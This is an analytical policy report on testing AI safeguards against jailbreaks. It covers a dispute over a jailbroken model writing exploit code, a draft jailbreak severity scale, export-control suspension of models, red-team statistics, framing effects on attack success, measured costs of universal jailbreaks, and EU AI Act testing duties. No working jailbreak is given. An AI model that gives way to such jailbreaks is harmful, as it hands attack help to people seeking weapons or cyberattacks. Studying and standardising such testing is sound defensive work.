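The margin also affects what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets through to behaviour that the classifier was blocking only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak, which unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, is more severe, and a universal jailbreak is more severe still. Anthropic classes every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. A wider margin puts more harmless behaviour behind the classifier, so there are more minor jailbreaks to find. A developer that blocked no security requests would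 never have a jailbreak to report. If the government withdrew models over any jailbreak, it would therefore punish developers for being cautious.

However, Anthropic decides where the margin ends. When Fable 5 returned, the company published a list of the security tasks its classifiers should block. Finding flaws that other tools can already find is in the low-risk part of the list, so most of what Amazon's researchers obtained falls well within the margin. Developing exploits is in the high-risk part, and Anthropic says it blocks automatic exploit generation. The code Fable 5 wrote, however simple, is therefore harder to dismiss as a precautionary case.

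To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which inconveniences programmers. The gain in safety was probably very small, because the system passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. The classifier is better understood as a concession to get the model back online.

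### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Neither side could appeal to an agreed measure of how severe a jailbreak is. Security specialists use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for ordinary software flaws, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* discusses a similar system for AI. Shortly after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of such a system, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, in which a reviewer scores each jailbreak on four axes.

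| Axis | What it measures | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack the same technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
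| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The reviewer adds up the scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times as serious as the one below. For example, if each level were five times as serious as the last, a CJS-4 would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1.

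Two rules limit the reviewer's discretion. If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0, no matter how easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise, the reviewer may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include that the developer cannot fix the problem soon or that the jailbreak combines with others into something worse.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in very widely used logging software that was made public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak would have scored as severe. A jailbreak that makes a present-day model find the same flaw is rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it and the capability gain is zero.

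A moving baseline makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, and it means developers don't have to guard knowledge that everyone already has. But a score can then fall without the world becoming safer. If one careless developer released a model that could find serious new vulnerabilities for anybody, the same ability obtained by jailbreaking a rival's model would soon score zero. Reviewers would need to date every score and record which tools they compared against. Biology trials that compare each new model with its latest rival have the same problem.

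If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the Amazon jailbreak would almost certainly have scored CJS-0. A reviewer who followed the draft would have stopped there without asking how many other tasks the technique worked on, which was the question the government cared about. The scale can account for this only if the reviewer tries the technique on the hardest tasks available before scoring capability gain, instead of grading only the examples the finder sent in.

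Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it had just lost its two best models for nearly three weeks over a finding that its own scale puts in the lowest category. It is refining the draft with its Glasswing partners, and it named Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies it was working with on a framework. All three sell AI services, so they would benefit from a high bar for government action. Anthropic did publish the draft and invite criticism, and the floor prevents a developer from arguing a high score down afterwards. But a developer that wants a low score only has to show that some other tool can do the same, and the draft would be more convincing if an independent party made that comparison.

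Anthropic has also opened a channel for researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 that involve hacking. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* praises it because researchers do not have to sign a secrecy agreement and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. But researchers are not paid, and the channel does not cover jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons.

### Export-control law as an off switch

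The Commerce Department controls exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. It normally publishes lists of what needs a licence, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately and immediately imposes a licence requirement on that company. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It had never used one so broadly, against every foreign national in the world.

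Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about foreign intelligence some factual basis. But a rule about those countries does not readily explain why users in Canada or Japan were cut off.

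A deeper legal problem is that Anthropic had not obviously exported anything. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be controlling. The model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are the easiest to treat as technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question. An answer could count as technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item such as an attack tool, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, not any particular kind of answer. That leaves access itself, the ability to send the model a question.

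Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat access as an export. The department had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had the power. The government's best reply is distillation, in which a foreign laboratory asks a model enormous numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained of this. But engineers can sometimes recover source code from a finished program, and the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States still exclude finished programs.

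Members of the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask about the order's implications for other AI developers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week later, which restored the company's access.

At the July hearing Kessler confirmed that the letter had not gone through the review by other departments that an ordinary export licence requires. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies. Officials have some justification for acting quickly and secretly when they think the public already has access to a dangerous ability, since a published notice could tell attackers where to look. Speed and secrecy are much harder to justify after the emergency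 has passed, and the department has still not explained what would make it act again.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that the department publish criteria for distinguishing a fault the developer can patch from a national security emergency. CAISI would evaluate the model, and restrictions would require its written finding. Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, adds that the government lacks proportionate remedies. For Fable 5, these could have included requiring a fix by a deadline or limiting the suspension to security tasks.

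Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants this done through a transparent process set out in law. It also argues that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop every leading developer from releasing anything. The AI Security Institute has broken into every system it tested, which supports this argument.

### Testing before release, or a licence?

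The government already had a way to test models when it shut down Fable 5. CAISI signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that CAISI may test models both before and after release. These agreements give CAISI information but no power to restrict a model. The June order also gave the NSA the leading role in judging models and CAISI's parent institute a supporting one.

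Anthropic made further commitments to the government to get its models back. For models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and lend them staff during the tests. It will tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, share its new safeguards for independent testing and provide computing power for joint research. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to coordinate with the government on future models. The company negotiated these terms in private, so they offer little guidance to the next developer in the same position.

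OpenAI came under the new system on 26 June, when, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that such a process should not become the "long-term default". On 8 July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

The White House finished the voluntary framework in early August but decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on people briefed on the framework, says the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, a developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from across the administration would carry out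 the review, with no single office in charge. In October, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress was still asking, in his Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026), which models the framework covers, who may see it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. No law requires a developer to submit a model, but the government has shown what it can do to a company that resists. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order. An official had told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress, also describes the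 result as involuntary pre-approval, so the criticism does not come only from the president's opponents.

The administration can answer that Trump ruled out licensing, but he did so only for the section on reviewing models. He left agencies' other legal powers untouched, including the export powers that Lutnick used. Before the shutdown, Just Security argued that the courts would quickly block any mandatory licensing without a basis in law. The courts offer less protection when companies comply with requests without suing.

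A formal licence would in some ways be better for developers, because the law would have to specify who needs one, what they must prove, how long the decision takes and how to appeal. Developers currently have none of these protections. Conner also worries that a president could show favouritism by secretly delaying one company's model while approving a competitor's. He accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to define the power and the courts to review its use.

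The strongest argument for keeping tests secret is that publishing them would help developers train for them and attackers find the gaps. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export law has long used a compromise, in which regulators published the strength of encryption that triggered a review but kept their assessment methods classified. They could do the same for AI by publishing the level of hacking ability that triggers a review and the severity of jailbreak that justifies a suspension. Earlier government access to the model would not by itself have prevented the June shutdown, because the government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release and, according to a source close to Anthropic, knew the launch date and did not object.

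## Proposals for a common standard of safeguard testing

Government testers and private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Three days after the release, Anthropic and the US government could not agree on whether the safeguards were good enough, partly because nobody had settled beforehand what the testing had to show. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 paper by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposes a way to settle this for biology, one of the subjects that developers guard most heavily. It makes seven recommendations that developers could follow now and outlines a fuller standard.

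### GovAI's seven recommendations

Developers have no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, compare them across products, or decide how much stronger they should become as models improve. Each company describes its safeguards in its own terms. Meta, for example, claimed a 98% refusal rate on bioweapons for its Muse Spark model, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). A reader cannot learn from that figure alone which requests Meta used, how hard anyone tried to get around the refusals, or how many harmless questions the model also refused.

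GovAI wants developers to run shared benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and to publish the results for each category of biological risk. An overall average can hide a serious gap. If a model refuses 980 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and all 20 failures fall in a category of 50, it answers 40% of the requests in that category. Developers would also publish the share of harmless questions that their safeguards block, so that a model that refuses everything could not get a perfect score.

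Candidates for a shared benchmark include one in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which covers both safety and usefulness, and an early benchmark for resistance to jailbreaks, described in MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. Grading the answers is difficult, though. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of AI assistants for biology, reports what the safeguards did but not whether they removed dangerous content, because its automated grading failed a check on new answers.

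A fixed list of questions mostly shows how a model responds to people who simply ask. GovAI therefore also wants a standard way of reporting how easily testers got past the safeguards and how well the model performed once they had. Performance matters because a model can comply with a harmful request and still give a useless answer. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly warns that its results do not measure whether an answer was accurate or a novice could have used it.

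Developers often offer one model in several forms, such as a chat app, a service for programmers and a version for vetted customers, each with different safeguards. GovAI recommends judging each major form separately instead of making one judgement about the model. Anthropic's experience supports this, since for eleven months its contractors used its models on platforms where the biology classifiers were not running. Reporting on each platform would have required someone to check whether they were running, a gap that a single report on the model would have missed.

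Company policies usually tie safeguards to capability thresholds, so a model that has just crossed one threshold and a model that has nearly reached the next can face the same requirements. Anthropic, for instance, promises to maintain or improve the same protections for any model between CB-1 and CB-2. GovAI wants developers to specify how they will strengthen safeguards within that range as biological uplift grows.

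GovAI also asks developers to report how they reassess their safeguards after new findings. An assessment of Fable 5 written on its release day would have needed revising within three days. The AI Security Institute gives similar advice in its principles for safeguard evaluation. It recommends that a developer write out its full argument that its safeguards meet their requirements and will continue to, show it to outside reviewers, and perhaps publish a redacted version.

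The last two recommendations concern legitimate research. As models become more useful to scientists, GovAI wants developers to give vetted researchers trusted access, and to add other oversight wherever they relax the model's own restrictions. This oversight could be closer monitoring of accounts, or a named person at each laboratory who is responsible for how its staff use the model. Vetting people's qualifications would not be enough, because the users in Anthropic's five biology cases were all working scientists.

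These recommendations mostly concern what developers report and plan, and do not set a pass mark. A developer could follow all seven and still release a poorly protected model, though everyone could see that it was poorly protected. GovAI acknowledges that today's tests concentrate on the model and leave out much of the protection around it, such as access checks and monitoring after release. The fuller standard it outlines would combine results for the model and these other safeguards into "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. A single level would be easy for a regulator to use, but its meaning would depend on how much weight the standard gave each part. Strict identity checks, for example, might make up for weak refusals against a casual attacker but not against a malicious researcher who passes the checks.

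### Results with and without safeguards

Developers also differ in which version of a model they test. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that policymakers need results for the same model with and without its safeguards. They work through the four possible combinations of results.

| | Refuses dangerous requests reliably | Does not refuse them reliably |
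|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability without safeguards** | Low risk, probably even if the developer publishes the weights | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| **Dangerous ability without safeguards** | May be safe on the company's own servers, with restrictions, but not as an open-weight model | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

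A company that reports only a high refusal rate could be in either row of the first column, and one that reports only that its model has dangerous abilities could be in either column of the bottom row.

When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025, they found that few gave results both with and without safeguards. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards. Anthropic had used "low-refusal" versions of its models without stating how often they still refused, and had not reported results with safeguards. Meta's one sentence on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for Llama 3.1 did not make clear which version it had tested. Meta had also described some models in its cybersecurity tests as having no guardrails, but those models kept refusing requests, so the tests may have understated what they could do. OpenAI did best,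 with detailed comparisons for its o1 model, while DeepSeek's report on its V3 model had no safety evaluation. These practices have changed since, but they explain why a standard would need to define its terms.

Other researchers have already drafted a standard for reporting tests of capability. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to produce STREAM, which lists what a company should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that each included useful details the others left out. A standard of the kind GovAI proposes would cover tests of safeguards.

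Full disclosure is risky because a detailed account of what a model can do without safeguards helps attackers see which models are worth breaking. Bowen and colleagues propose that developers give the details to approved government bodies and publish a less detailed account that states, at a minimum, whether the model crossed each threshold.

### Effort instead of pass or fail

The AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so all of them would fail a pass-or-fail test. The institute instead records how long an expert needs to find one. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of its researchers, reports that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released six months apart. This fortyfold improvement, which the institute has published, is real progress, but seven hours is still only one working day.

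The time needed to get past safeguards also depends on the subject. For one model, Davies says, testers needed about 5 hours on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. A company that published only the first figure would give a misleading picture of the whole product. Scores on capability tests accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks, and Davies attributes the improvement in safeguards to companies' work on classifiers and extra training. Regulators therefore cannot expect safeguards to improve just because models become more capable.

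FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, has measured attackers' effort in money. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, it ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated what an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break across every subject tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000. Because the conditions were the same for all four models, these results show the differences between developers much more clearly than GAO's test could.

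FAR.AI assumed an attacker who makes little effort, and found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. Its result for the best models also covers only its own attacks. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave runs FAR.AI. Other people had found that jailbreak using other methods, so it is consistent with FAR.AI's result.

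The effort needed to jailbreak a model can also fall suddenly. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A measurement in hours or dollars should therefore include a date and a general description of the methods used. It also covers only the effort of finding a jailbreak, which others can avoid if the finder publishes it. Scales for scoring a single jailbreak, such as Anthropic's, account for this by rating how easily an attacker could obtain it.

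AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes how a developer could use these measurements to make a decision, by combining them with the other parts of a risk estimate, including how long attackers would persist. Suppose 100 people want a model's help with a weapon, and 70 of them would spend ten minutes getting past its safeguards but only 10 would spend seven hours. Raising the time needed from ten minutes to seven hours would then reduce the number who succeed from 70 to 10, provided nobody shares the method. People's persistence is much harder to measure than the time needed, so the final estimate is less precise than it looks. However, a regulator can see and dispute each assumption.

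After release, the developer would keep estimating the risk, for instance by paying outsiders for new jailbreaks, and would strengthen its safeguards or restrict the product if the estimate rose too high. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers have begun exploring structured arguments of this kind.

### What 1,000 failed attempts show

A developer that finds no jailbreak also has to explain how strong that evidence is. Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts to get a dangerous answer, and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 1,000 fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>1,000</sup>, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that this kind of attempt succeeds less than about 0.3% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided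 by the number of attempts.

At a success rate of 0.3%, a patient attacker would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. To bring the upper limit on that rate down to 0.01%, the red team would need to fail about 30,000 times in a row.

Real attempts are also rarely independent. If the 1,000 prompts were small variations on ten ideas, and variations on one idea tend to succeed or fail together, the team has run closer to ten tests than 1,000. Ten failed attempts show only that the success rate is probably below 26%.

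The limit applies only to the kind of attempt the team made, not to methods nobody tried. A system could have survived 1,000 attempts in January 2026 and still failed against the AI Security Institute's automated attack in February, even though the calculation was correct. The best protection against untried methods is a varied team with plenty of time, but the value of such a team is hard to express as a percentage.

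The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, has found that common benchmark practices often fail to quantify this kind of uncertainty properly, as Executive Gov reports in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*. A safeguard standard could at least require developers to publish the number of attempts, how varied they were and the limit they support, instead of only stating that testers found no universal jailbreak.

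### How the setup of a test changes its result

NIST issued *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a set of voluntary guidelines, in January 2025 as a second draft for public comment. It recommends giving red teams that test safeguards a clear task, a measure of success and a reason to succeed, and choosing members for their expertise and their independence from the developer.

NIST's most useful recommendation is that developers compare the red team's skills, time and resources with those of the attacker they are worried about. If the team has less, the developer should make its task easier, perhaps by giving it extra access to the model or by splitting a hard task into parts. Without such adjustments, six days of testing by a small team is weak evidence of what a hostile state could do in a year. NIST also asks developers to record who was on the team, what they were trying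 to do, how long they had and how far they got.

Recent research suggests adding the team's exact instructions to that record. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that they had little in common. Some gave testers thirty minutes and others two weeks, and some never defined a harmful answer. The researchers then rewrote the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions that named different harms in more or less detail. An AI attacker followed each version against five models, for 22,500 attacks in all.

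Changing only the wording of the instructions changed how often the attacks worked. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the harm very broadly or very precisely than when they fell in between, and more often when the instructions were short or long than when they were of medium length. Successes were more common with instructions that included examples and less common with those that defined harm explicitly. Human testers may respond differently, but Feffer and colleagues found similar patterns when they used a more advanced model as both attacker and target. A company's choice of instructions could therefore make its safeguards look stronger, even if the company didn't intend this and reported nothing false.

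Test results also depend on how a successful attack is defined. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then had eight automated judges from this research mark the same answers from two older open-weight models. For one type of attack, the judges' estimates of the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human marker's estimates for the two models were close, at 4.2% and 5.0%. One automated judge rated the first model more than twice as vulnerable as the second, and another rated them the other way round.

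Some of these disagreements came from different definitions of harm. A judge that treats every answer except a refusal as a successful attack will include harmless jokes. Other disagreements came from mistakes, as when one judge marked refusals as harmful because they mentioned bombs. Wan and colleagues relied on one person's marking, so their human scores are also open to dispute. They advise stating the definition of harm, checking the automated judge against a sample marked by people, and seeing whether the conclusion holds with a different judge. For questions about weapons, a regulator would also want specialists to check the sample, since an ordinary reader cannot tell a workable answer from a confident but useless one.

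### Why no general guard can be perfect

A common standard has to tolerate some errors, partly because no program can perfectly enforce every possible policy on a model's answers. Amer, Kinczel and Long proved this in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026). They define a policy as the set of answers that should be blocked, and a guard as a program that reads a model's answers and decides which to block. If the model can produce any finite text, a guard that makes no mistakes exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always work out whether a given text breaks it.

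A perfect guard for a policy is possible if and only if an algorithm can decide whether any given text violates that policy. For some policies, no such algorithm can exist. One example is a ban on all text that would cause damage if someone ran it as a program, because no general method can predict what every possible program will do.

For a policy like that, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only a finite number, an engineer could list and correct them, which would produce the perfect guard that cannot exist. A guard that never lets a forbidden answer through must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones.

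Amer and colleagues stress that their proof sets no minimum on the average error rate and does not show that safeguards are ineffective. Infinitely many mistakes can still be a tiny fraction of all answers, and some rules, such as a fixed list of banned phrases, can be enforced exactly. The proof does not excuse a company whose chatbot fails one time in ten, because it does not rule out reducing that rate to one in a million.

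The proof rules out a law that requires developers to block every dangerous answer and no harmless ones, where "dangerous" depends on an answer's meaning or effect. Amer and colleagues propose that lawmakers instead set a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated kind of attacker. The measures of effort that AISI discusses fit this form. For example, a law could require that a skilled tester with 100 hours succeed in fewer than a given share of attempts. Lawmakers could reasonably impose absolute bans in some other cases. When an AI agent runs software, a monitor that can observe and block every action can enforce a ban on specific actions exactly.

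The paper also warns against treating every refusal as a gain in safety, since a blocked answer might have contained a warning or a remedy. This is another reason to publish data on both wrongful refusals and failures to refuse.

### Who should test, and on what terms

Developers know their systems best and can test them earliest, but they also want to release them. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) found that between 62% and 87% of the experts surveyed, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would be effective. Without such audits, much depends on each company's goodwill. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* credits Anthropic with letting selected companies and agencies prepare for Mythos before its wider release, but calls this an ad hoc success that relied on one company choosing to act responsibly.

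Government testers often have the best access. By May 2026, CAISI, the US testing centre within NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Some covered unreleased models. CAISI's evaluators can also work in classified settings, which suits tests involving questions about weapons.

The public learns little from this work. In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out President Trump's new order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It could withhold details that would help an attacker and still publish a summary of how long testers took or whether a model met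 a standard.

Independent researchers can publish, but they take legal risks that official testers do not. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that testing a model for harmful answers breaks most developers' terms of use, and that legal protections for security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. They report that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report jailbreaks involving chemical or biological weapons, and that both require researchers to sign secrecy agreements. Anthropic's agreement bars researchers from disclosing even flaws it has already fixed without its consent. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model would give guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

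NIST's draft recommends that developers consider waiving their terms of service and legal liability for red teams. A blanket waiver would be a mistake, because an attacker could claim to be a researcher after being caught. A safer version would protect people who register beforehand, stop once they have shown the flaw, report it promptly and keep dangerous material private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers tell governments and other affected developers at once, and describe their findings in general terms after the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed.

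They also propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them and pass them to every affected company. It would be modelled on a US centre that has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. Companies could no longer grade their own failures, which they have an incentive to understate. The proposal would probably bring work to organisations like Gleave's, which already tests models for developers, but the case for independent grading does not depend on who does it.

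### Training to the test

If developers know the questions in a common test, they can train their models to refuse those questions and little else, which would raise their scores without much improving their safeguards.

One remedy is to keep the test questions secret, which makes them harder to train for. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data withheld from developers, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But with secret questions, a company that fails cannot check whether it was marked fairly, and outsiders cannot judge whether the questions were any good. A testing body could partly address these problems by publishing its method and retired questions, and by having a second group of specialists review the current ones.

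It is harder to train a model to pass tests by human red-teamers than to pass a fixed benchmark, because people change their approach when a model refuses. Human red-teamers are also expensive, and two teams will not produce exactly the same result. A regulator could use a fixed benchmark to compare products cheaply and save the human testers for models with dangerous capabilities, where a misleadingly good score would do the most harm.

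FAR.AI has published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that any leading model should withstand, based on defences that other developers already use. Some of the jailbreaks that worked in its tests came from material that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. The aim is partly for developers to train their models to resist these known attacks, which would stop many of the people most likely to try a jailbreak. FAR.AI withholds some attacks and plans to update the list, and it warns that meeting the standard does not certify a model as secure.

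## The European Union's rules for the most capable models

The European Union legally requires developers of the most capable AI models to carry out adversarial testing, but has not set a pass mark. Under its AI Act, each developer decides how much risk is acceptable and must be able to justify that decision to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and has so far mainly asked questions.

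### Which models count

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so that any harm could spread across the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act presumes a model belongs to this group if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

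A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. When it does, it can argue that the model is less capable than the threshold implies. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a developer cannot postpone them by starting a dispute. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer.

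Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It did not delay enforcement of the rules for models.

### Four duties and a voluntary code

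Article 55 of the Act gives developers of these models four duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and misuse. The AI Office can later ask for the testing records.

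The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Commission and the member states have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

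### From a list of risks to a release

The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces its full text. A developer that signs the chapter starts by writing a safety framework, much like the policies that Anthropic and OpenAI already publish, and approves it at least two weeks before release.

The developer then identifies the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks and write scenarios showing how each could lead to harm.

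The developer next sets the levels of risk it will accept. For each of the four compulsory risks, it defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It then adds a safety margin, which must allow for people getting around the safeguards. It may go ahead only if it judges both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable.

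When testing the model, the developer must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as the attackers in its scenarios would. To keep refusals from making the model look less capable than it is, testers get the version with the fewest safeguards and enough engineering help to spot refusals. The chapter suggests that at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks.

Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Fine-tuning means further training, which can remove a model's refusals. The more a decision to release depends on a particular safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer must test it. This is sensible, because a model that knows little chemistry can safely have weak chemistry refusals. The developer must also consider how likely the safeguard is to weaken later. The chapter does not specify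 how many hours or attempts make a test thorough.

Independent evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first applies if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a model that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code appeared. The developer must show that the new model scores no higher on tests of ability, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and that the developer has no reason to expect greater danger. The second applies if the developer searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but found no qualified evaluators. It must then treat the lack of outside testing as an extra source of uncertainty. The second exception is easier to abuse, since a developer that offers poor terms may attract few applicants.

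The developer puts the results in a Model Report, which the AI Office must receive by the time the model goes on sale. In it, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. It also compares the risk with and without safeguards, as Bowen and colleagues had urged companies to do, and lists the subjects on which the model should refuse. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it submits a shorter one on time. The AI Office does not have to approve the model before release.

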